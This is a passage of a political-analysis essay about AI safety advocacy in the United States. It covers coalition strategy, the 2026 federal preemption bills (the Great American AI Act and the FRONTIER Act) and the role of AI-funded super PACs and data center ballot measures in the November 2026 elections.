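Coalitions have also won more positive demands, but slowly. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which brought together former slaves, members of Parliament, lawyers and religious leaders against an industry deeply embedded in the economy. The campaigners founded their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the trade 20 years later, in 1807, which is too slow for an advocate who expects superintelligence within five years.

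### Should AI safety join the left?

McCoy also argues for an alliance between people who fear extinction from AI and people who worry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls the latter worries "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is that a small set of billionaire investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody, and that people who fear extinction are describing the same problem from another angle.

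One version of the argument is that long before any AI system escapes human control, a company that can replace its workers no longer has to bargain with them, and one rich enough to sway elections has less to fear from regulators. The same few executives will then decide whether to release a dangerous model. People on the left have organized against concentrated private wealth for well over a century, so on this view AI safety advocates should join them instead of starting from nothing. Transformer's writer thinks it was no accident that Bernie Sanders was the first in Washington to reach this view. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026.

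One reply is that such alliances could make Republican votes harder to win. After the November elections Democrats had 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if no Democrat defected, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and eleven to approve a treaty. Republican senators can work with an advocate who also talks to Sanders, but they would have more trouble explaining a vote for something their voters regard as a left-wing cause.

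Another reply is that some potential allies on the left doubt that AI is powerful at all, and others distrust AI safety advocates. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil".

The two concerns can also lead to opposite policies. People who mainly fear concentrated power might want to break up the biggest AI companies or make powerful models freely available. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI might prefer a few closely watched developers, because the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will be careless. The two groups can work together on audits and legal liability, but they would disagree about how many companies should build these systems.

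McCoy's case is stronger in states where Democrats can pass laws by themselves. Advocates could also make it to conservatives. Ngo associated fear of concentrated power with Republicans, and many conservatives dislike technology billionaires. Ruth could tell a Republican club that no company should make decisions this large without oversight. She would then be accepting McCoy's account of the problem but not his choice of allies.

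### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in September 2025 that allies with other motives would take over the movement. He thinks the arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to attract many people, so organizers would have to use people's anger about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. People who join a movement for a particular demand tend to see any change to that demand as a betrayal.

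That is a problem for AI safety because its demands have to change with the technology. Leicht thinks a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, would already be stuck with an unworkable policy. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. AI safety campaigners have no similar way to show that the risk of extinction has fallen, so members would drift toward demands with visible results, which would mostly be their allies' demands.

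He also expected a movement to damage the credibility AI safety already had. Politicians care about 5,000 angry callers mainly as a sign of a wider public mood. If they learned that a funder had organized the callers, they could dismiss them all, including people who would have called anyway. The public would also blame respectable research groups for what the most extreme protesters did.

Something like this happened with Sherman. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Radicals don't always hurt moderates, though. Social Change Lab found that when Insulate Britain blocked major roads, the public disliked the tactic but paid more attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won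 policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when people can tell the radicals and moderates apart, but he doubts they could in AI safety, where the same funders may pay for both.

McCoy and Sherman answered this view in Transformer. McCoy called it "anti-politics". He said Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the people who organize will shape what it does. Sherman's main worry is extinction too, but he thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to address it, and he said those who refuse aren't making progress. Rogers thinks specialists underestimate how much of a complex subject the public can follow. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist now in AI safety, sides with Leicht. He expects passionate people with a poor understanding of AI to overwhelm any such alliance, and gives arguments about data centers' water use as an example.

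Two of Leicht's worries look weaker than they did in 2025. ARI, which specializes in AI policy, had openly campaigned against the moratorium, and 99 senators still voted to remove it, so organized support doesn't automatically discredit a cause. The demands have also become more stable. By mid-2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also required audits.

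The fear of capture is harder to dismiss. Leicht's alternative was a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency. His example was Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material, but within a year Encode had joined a very broad alliance.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had long wanted to preempt state laws. Trahan had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, but said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her that Congress couldn't wait.

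Each group got something, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the safety half. Large developers of the most advanced models would have to publish and follow plans for avoiding catastrophes, report safety incidents, and hire independent, government-licensed organizations to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The list of risks included loss of control. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the system on $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

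In exchange, states would lose the power, for three years, to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI after its release, and general laws on civil rights, privacy, employment and child sexual abuse material would stay in force.

Opponents had organized before they could read any of this. In a May 21 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), more than forty groups asked Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws". The signers included the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and many groups founded by bereaved parents, along with Encode and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on AI safety. ARI, Encode and others had also started a petition in Trahan's state, and it had over 3,800 signatures when Encode announced it.

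ARI then bought advertisements in Trahan's district. The columnist Keller hated them, and describes two in *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*. One showed civil rights marches from the 1960s, claimed that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll those rights back, and said that Trahan was taking their side. The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots linked to a suicide and a school shooting. By Keller's account, neither mentioned catastrophic risk or what the bill would do about it.

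In mid-June, 203 state legislators from 42 states also objected to preemption in a letter that ARI helped organize. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, according to the Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). Opposition therefore came from both parties, though Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's own state were among the objectors.

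### Why ARI said no

In ARI's statement when the draft appeared, Carson said the bill would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). He argued that states had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". When ARI announced the advertisements, he had also said that Congress could pass AI safeguards in many ways without eliminating state protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*).

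In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, the group also predicted that companies would use the clause to get courts to strike down state laws that the sponsors never meant to affect.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also had a reason directly related to safety. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, its paper, objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. A group that believes this could reject a trade of state powers for federal audits on safety grounds alone, regardless of what unions want.

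### Leicht's reading, and a lawyer's

In *The Flood*, Leicht thinks alliances were a large part of the reason AI safety groups attacked a bill that would have given them much of what they wanted. To beat the moratorium, they had committed themselves to an alliance so wide that its members agreed on little else. Child-safety groups, unions and populists "would never go for" a bill that gave up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. AI safety groups had also bet that later bills would be better because public concern was rising.

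Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he had earlier urged safety advocates to make this kind of deal with the tech right. He also says the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. He worries more about the lesson for the next politician. Someone who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may decide that proposing a new idea will only get her an attack ad. Keller, who isn't an AI specialist, also complained that ARI was alienating an ally and discouraging others from working with Republicans.

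Leicht's remedy is to have more organizations, with different politics and donors, so that at least one is always free to take a deal the others refuse. He concedes that there is a serious case for one big coalition, because no Democrat can win by opposing labor, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once.

Whether the alliance stood in the way depends partly on what the clause would have done. Trahan's office said the clause would override one California law on training data and part of another on watermarking, and turn the state safety laws into federal ones. If that is right, unions and parents would have lost little under the clause.

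In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who works on catastrophic risks from AI, expected courts to read the clause more broadly. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a case about a federal law that stops states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court held that this law also overrode a California ban on selling certain meat, because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, a state law on chatbots for children might be overridden if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct.

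Bullock called the safety half of the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that the bill as written would do more harm than good. His main reason was that it would block stronger state laws in the following three years, when the risks would be greater. He represents neither parents nor unions, so his conclusion shows that a person could reject the draft on AI safety grounds alone. He also expected most AI safety groups and child-safety advocates to support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if the sponsors made it override only the state laws it replaced. That contradicts Leicht, who thought the allies would never accept such a trade.

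Leicht is more convincing about how the groups behaved. The signatories of the May letter rejected any deal before they had seen one. ARI's advertisements didn't mention to voters that the bill contained strong safety rules, and the one about civil rights was exaggerated, given how many civil rights laws the draft preserved. The alliance probably affected the opposition's timing and tone more than its conclusion.

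### What became of the bill

The sponsors revised the draft and split most of it into eleven bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On July 23 they introduced the safety rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. The act would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place laws protecting minors and rules for people who deploy or use AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

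This was close to the narrow trade Bullock had asked for, so it partly tested Leicht's claim. Encode had signed the letter against any deal, but its general counsel now called the bill "meaningfully better" and a step in the right direction, though he said important issues remained. His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that also quotes Bullock and Leicht but no union. Trahan's office was obviously choosing friendly reactions, but Encode, at least, did not treat the letter as binding.

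Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less favorable. Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some concerns, but objected that state rules would lapse immediately while the federal audit system would take years to set up. The bill had also dropped the three-year limit on preemption. Another of his objections was purely about safety, since companies would decide for themselves whether releasing a high-risk model was acceptable. ARI was more careful here than in its advertisements and did not suggest that it would reject every bill containing preemption.

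After Democrats won Congress, the terms changed again. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a version with "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's bill before losing their majority on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Neither version was law at the start of December.

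ARI can argue that refusing worked, since each version was better for the states than the one before, apart from the lost time limit. But the advertisements may have had little to do with it. Trahan's office credited the first revision to seven weeks of comments from many groups, and the second came after an election. Leicht can point out that a bill with support from both parties might now lose its Republican author, and that a Democratic bill still needs Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. If Congress passes the stronger version in 2027, ARI's refusal will look right. If Congress passes nothing for three years, refusing the June draft may look like a mistake, though only if that draft could have passed.

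### When an alliance limits its members

An alliance limits what Ruth can accept when a bill would help her and hurt a partner. Suppose her group, a parents' group and a union have promised to oppose any bill that harms one of them. Here is how each group might score the parts of a bill, using invented numbers.

| Part of the bill | Ruth's group | Parents' group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal audits of advanced AI | +5 | +1 | 0 |
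| Ends state laws on audits | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends state laws on chatbots | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Ends state laws on AI in hiring | 0 | 0 | −4 |

If the bill has only the first two parts, the totals are +3, +1 and 0, and nobody has to oppose it. With all four parts, the totals are +3, −3 and −4. Ruth would take that bill if she were alone, but she has promised not to.

The sponsors could win the others' consent by adding a federal chatbot law worth 5 points to the parents and a hiring law worth 5 to the union, which would leave everyone better off. But a bill that covers so much has to pass through many committees. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its sponsors had introduced it as one bill. When they split it up, the bill with the safety rules had little else in it for unions.

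What Ruth promises her allies also matters. If she joins a campaign against one moratorium, her obligation ends with the vote. If she promises to oppose preemption in any form, she can no longer offer it as a concession, which she may need to do later. It is possibly her most valuable concession, since preemption is what the companies most want. Encode could change its position because the sponsors changed the bill and because it evidently didn't depend on the other signatories to survive. A group that relies on one partner for its money or its crowds would find it harder to change position.

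An alliance changes what Ruth can say sooner than it changes what she can accept. Even if nobody forbids her to mention extinction, a joint leaflet with room for only one message will probably be about children or jobs, because the partners will choose something that suits all their members. She may also hesitate to say in public that a partner is wrong about data centers and water. These limits matter less if she keeps publishing under her own name, as ARI did with its detailed objections to the FRONTIER Act.

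Before Ruth signs the residents' letter, she should ask that it cover only one decision by the county. She could also tell the residents that she may one day support a federal bill they oppose. If they still want her signature, she can sign and go on talking about superintelligence at her own meetings. She should also look for Republican residents to sign, because if every name above hers belongs to a local Democrat, readers will assume she is one too.

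## What the 2026 US elections showed

Some of the residents who wanted Ruth's signature may have voted on data centers themselves in November 2026, since almost half of the country's 41 local ballot measures about them were in Ohio. Americans elected a new Congress the same day, after AI companies' investors, employees and critics had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to influence the results. Their spending was a rough test of three approaches: backing supporters of AI safety in both parties, attacking politicians close to the AI industry, and helping the industry's allies without saying much about AI.

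### What the advertisements talked about

Most of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Public First, the largest network on the safety side, has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, lead the network and want stricter rules for AI companies. Carson also led ARI's fight against Trahan's draft bill.

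People often describe Public First as Anthropic's network, which is roughly right. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. The nonprofit still passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs in a single reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money presumably came from other donors, many of them anonymous.

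The rival network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It also has an arm for each party.

The two networks rarely argued about AI on television. In June the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported that both had largely avoided mentioning it. In Utah, where Public First's side spent more than $950,000 to help Representative Celeste Maloy in her Republican primary, an advertisement quoted Trump's assurance that she would "never let you down". Another AI-funded advertisement praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Viewers had little way of knowing that either was connected to AI. So although Public First supported both parties, most of its advertisements didn't test either a universal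 message about AI or one aimed at a specific concern.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together made AI money their issue. Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance in June with support from technology workers, and it had less than $400,000 in July. It said it aimed to "make AI money politically toxic". A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage says the groups see the problem as who controls AI, not the technology.

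*Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that in several states where the two groups had targets, Democratic groups attacked Republican incumbents for a 2025 vote that would have gutted state AI laws. Curi doesn't say which group paid for which advertisement, but the message suits a campaign against AI money. It is about whose side a politician is on, so a voter could accept it without any opinion about what AI might do. None of the advertisements these reporters describe was about extinction.

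### Who won, and what it cost

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* has the most complete count of the two big networks' candidates. Gage counted the attacking groups' targets on November 6.

| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Backed 17 candidates for Congress, from both parties | 10 won seats |
| Leading the Future | Backed 48 candidates for Congress, many in safe seats | 41 won seats, with two races still undecided |
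| Tomorrow Together | Attacked six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Attacked four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Gage also writes that Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which matches the general election results she lists. The winning Democrats included Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. Among the Republicans, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won and four others lost. But her summary leaves out the June primaries, in which the candidate Public First spent the most on, a Democrat, lost.

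The attacking groups' record of "11 for 11" counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Ten politicians lost, nine of them Republicans. Other outlets' reports agree with Gage where they overlap. CBS News (2026) reported Sherrod Brown's victory over Husted. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* lists Kansas among the Senate seats Democrats gained, and Tomorrow Together had attacked Senator Roger Marshall there.

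According to Gage, Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. She names three losses, all by Republicans: the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Her claim was slightly premature, because the network had also backed Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi, whose close race was still undecided.

Counts of the spending differ more. Gage gives $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, a figure from a tracker that collects federal filings every few hours (Transformer, *About This Tracker*). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. But NDTV Profit reports more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, or over $117 million for those two networks alone.

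The larger figures probably include spending that doesn't appear in federal filings on congressional races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. Late filings may explain other differences. For Darline Graham, the Republican who lost in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in the filings and $4.8 million in press reports.

### Alex Bores's primary

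The two networks fought openly about AI in one race, the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

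Leading the Future ran ads that presented Bores as untrustworthy and mentioned that he was supported in 2022 by a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. One ad included the line, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Public First's side praised Bores for the RAISE Act and for holding big technology companies to account.

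Both sides claimed to want AI safety, and Lasher campaigned on it too, so Bores's defeat doesn't show that voters rejected the issue. It's also unclear whether the attacks beat him. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that a backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin was sympathetic to Bores, and $15 million of advertising in his favor could also explain his rise.

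Lasher's victory speech is harder for AI safety advocates to explain away. He said he had "some news for the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat. Rogelberg (2026) put their combined spending at $27 million and summarized the news as telling both to get lost. Lasher treated the campaign for AI safety as one more AI company's attempt to choose a congressman. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds in making AI money a political liability, Public First could suffer too.

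The race also changed how the networks behaved. After OpenAI employees objected, Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, compared with $50.7 million spent in the primaries. By November, then, the big networks had mostly stopped spending in the races where the results would have been most informative.

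### Why the results can't show which message worked

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate seats in five states that Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier. About four in ten voters said their vote for Congress was meant to oppose Trump, and fewer than two in ten said it was meant to support him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). CBS News (2026) found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. A Republican in a close district was likely to lose that year regardless of what anyone said about AI.

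One House race in Florida suggests how much party mattered. Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, against Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 supporting Moskowitz earlier in the year, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Moskowitz won. Voters who wanted stricter AI rules would have had some reason to prefer Singer if they had known which group backed each candidate. This is only one race, but it fits the wider pattern in which the Democrats Public First backed won and Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute lost.

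The groups also chose their races. Leading the Future's 41 wins are less impressive because many of the winners ran in safe seats. In the Texas primaries, the group spent $747,550 on one candidate and $511,025 on another, though Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that neither race was ever close. A group that attacks politicians has the opposite incentive and will usually pick people it thinks can lose.

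A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose each of the nine targeted Republicans already had an 80% chance of losing, and the attacks raised it to 85%. If the races were independent, the chance that all nine would lose is

without the attacks: 0.80⁹ ≈ 0.13

with the attacks: 0.85⁹ ≈ 0.23.

Five points per race would be an excellent return for a small super PAC, but it would make a clean sweep less than twice as likely. The national mood also affects many races at once, which makes a sweep more likely with or without those five points and the evidence even weaker. The one Democrat on the list, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, can't have lost because of a Democratic wave, but a single defeat could have many other causes.

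Others also spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Anyone who saw an attack from Tomorrow Together had probably heard something similar from the Democratic candidate. Even heavy spending did not guarantee wins, since about half of Musk's money went to Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race.

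The argument that the backlash against AI did little for Democrats has the same problem. The Blaze's opinion essay *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) relies on an observation by Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, that Democrats running for governor who didn't support bans on data centers did better than those who did. But Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium in Texas, where a Democrat could win a remarkable victory with a smaller share of the vote than an ordinary Democrat gets in a more Democratic state.

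A fairer test would compare the drop in each targeted Republican's vote with the drop for similar Republicans who faced no attacks over AI. An even better test would be for a super PAC to randomly choose which towns see an advertisement about chatbots, one about AI money, or none. Campaigns rarely want to randomize their advertising in a race they are trying to win.

### The votes on data centers

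The local ballot measures are better evidence about a specific concern, because people voted on the issue itself and no candidate's party was involved. The side opposed to data centers won 40 of 41 measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

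The places that voted on data centers weren't a random sample either. A town usually holds such a vote because someone wants to build a data center and others have organized against it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against reading the votes as a national mandate, since some places want the investment.

Still, Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said Democratic and Republican areas differed little in how they voted on the restrictions. Advocates of messages about specific concerns had predicted roughly this. Residents who had never thought about superintelligence changed what technology companies could do in their towns.

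But it is unclear how much this helps someone who fears superintelligence. People worried about electricity bills and water. In focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some thought the buildings might be used to spy on them. A data center moratorium doesn't give a regulator new power to test an AI model.

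It might delay one, though. Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data center capacity planned for 2028, and Hinojosa wants construction to wait until the state passes new rules on issues such as water and power. Curi reports that nearly two-thirds of the country's planned 2028 capacity could face delays when other states whose elections might lead to restrictions are included. Most analysts didn't expect Democrats to block construction permanently, and companies can build elsewhere. Still, advocates who want AI development to slow down may have gained more from these neighbors' complaints than from the candidates Public First helped elect.

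### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Exit polls and post-election polls seem to disagree wildly about whether AI mattered.

| What pollsters asked | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a factor were AI and data centers in your vote? | 56% said crucial or major | Gage |
| What drove your vote? | 1% said AI | Mills |
| Will AI do society more harm than good? | Two-thirds said more harm | NDTV Profit |

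The 56% comes from NBC's exit poll. The 1% comes from Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, and he said AI was "literally the bottom option". The figures differ mostly because the two questions allowed different answers.

Suppose a voter is angry about grocery prices, worried about democracy and annoyed by a data center near her house. If a pollster asks how much AI and data centers mattered, she says they were a major factor, and she can say the same about every other issue on the list. If the pollster asks what drove her vote, she says grocery prices. Her answers are consistent, and she counts toward the 56% but not the 1%. If the two samples are comparable, about 55 of every 56 voters who called AI important cared more about something else.

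NBC's wording was also broader. A person who cares only about electricity bills can call "AI and data centers" a major factor but might never choose "AI" from a list of issues. A question can also leave AI out altogether. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that 39% of voters in CNN's exit poll named the economy as their top issue and 32% named democracy. The other 29% chose immigration, health care, foreign policy or crime, so nobody can have chosen AI.

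The low figure matters more for a campaign because it suggests that very few people would change parties over AI alone. Even those few can matter in a close race, since the margin shifts by two points if 1% of voters move from the Republican to the Democrat. The high figure is a better guide to what people will tolerate from the politicians they elect. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies and data centers ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters may well welcome a law on AI even if the prospect of it would never have decided their vote.

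### Did AI become a Democratic issue?

In September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, according to a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). In late November, a climate group said its exit poll of battleground voters showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centers (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*).

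The two polls can't measure a swing over those ten weeks, however large the difference looks, because the September question was about AI in general and the later one was about data centers, where Democrats had campaigned hardest. The climate group also had an interest in the answer. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reported from NBC's exit poll that by election day voters preferred Democrats on almost everything except immigration, so some of the Democrats' advantage on data centers was probably just their general advantage.

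Voters didn't divide neatly by party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, so many people who opposed one must still have voted Republican. Some Republican politicians had noticed this opposition. Mamo thought Governor Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. In Florida, Byron Donalds accepted Leading the Future's help, won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Politicization usually drives the parties apart, but these Republicans were moving, or trying to move, in the same direction as the Democrats.

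Republican strategists seemed to want more of this. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Carson also predicted that politicians in both parties would have to criticize technology companies by 2028.

Prominent Democrats, however, claimed the issue for themselves. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new Democratic majority had to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey said AI companies would get so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests for the paper. Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, said the results showed the "absolute catastrophe" of standing with the industry, as the Trump administration and Republicans had done.

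Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia went furthest, saying in his victory speech that technology executives were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. Advocates had wanted somebody that famous to mention extinction on election night. But Ossoff is a possible presidential candidate, he was speaking at a Democratic celebration, and he used the warning to attack the rich men who donate to his opponents. Merkley and Stecula found that this kind of party cue had pushed Republicans away from climate science. One speech won't push them away from AI safety, but two years of similar speeches might.

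The anger at technology billionaires had limits even among Democrats. On the same night, California voters appeared to be rejecting a 5% tax on people with more than $1 billion, which Gavin Newsom had opposed. A safety movement that relied entirely on this anger could find it less useful for passing laws than for winning primaries.

People also disagreed about whether to regulate AI one issue at a time. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with children but thought there wasn't time for that approach. He wanted product liability and a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Persily said specific harms and existential risk needed different laws, since lawsuits can address some harms but not an existential risk.

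After the June primaries, one forum commenter in the AI safety community suggested that supporters stop fighting over seats like Bores's, which a Democrat was certain to win, and instead recruit moderate Democrats worried about extinction to run against Republicans in swing districts. Such candidates would have done very well in November. But the commenter admitted that few people in the community live in those districts, and the plan would have given AI safety even more Democratic champions and no Republican ones.

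The election had much the same effect. Rutinel, Wiener and several other new Democrats arrived in Congress ready to work on AI, while most of the Republicans whom Public First had hoped would join them lost. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. That argument suited his network, which wants little regulation, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. But he was right, and Democrats hadn't won enough seats to reach 60 on their own.
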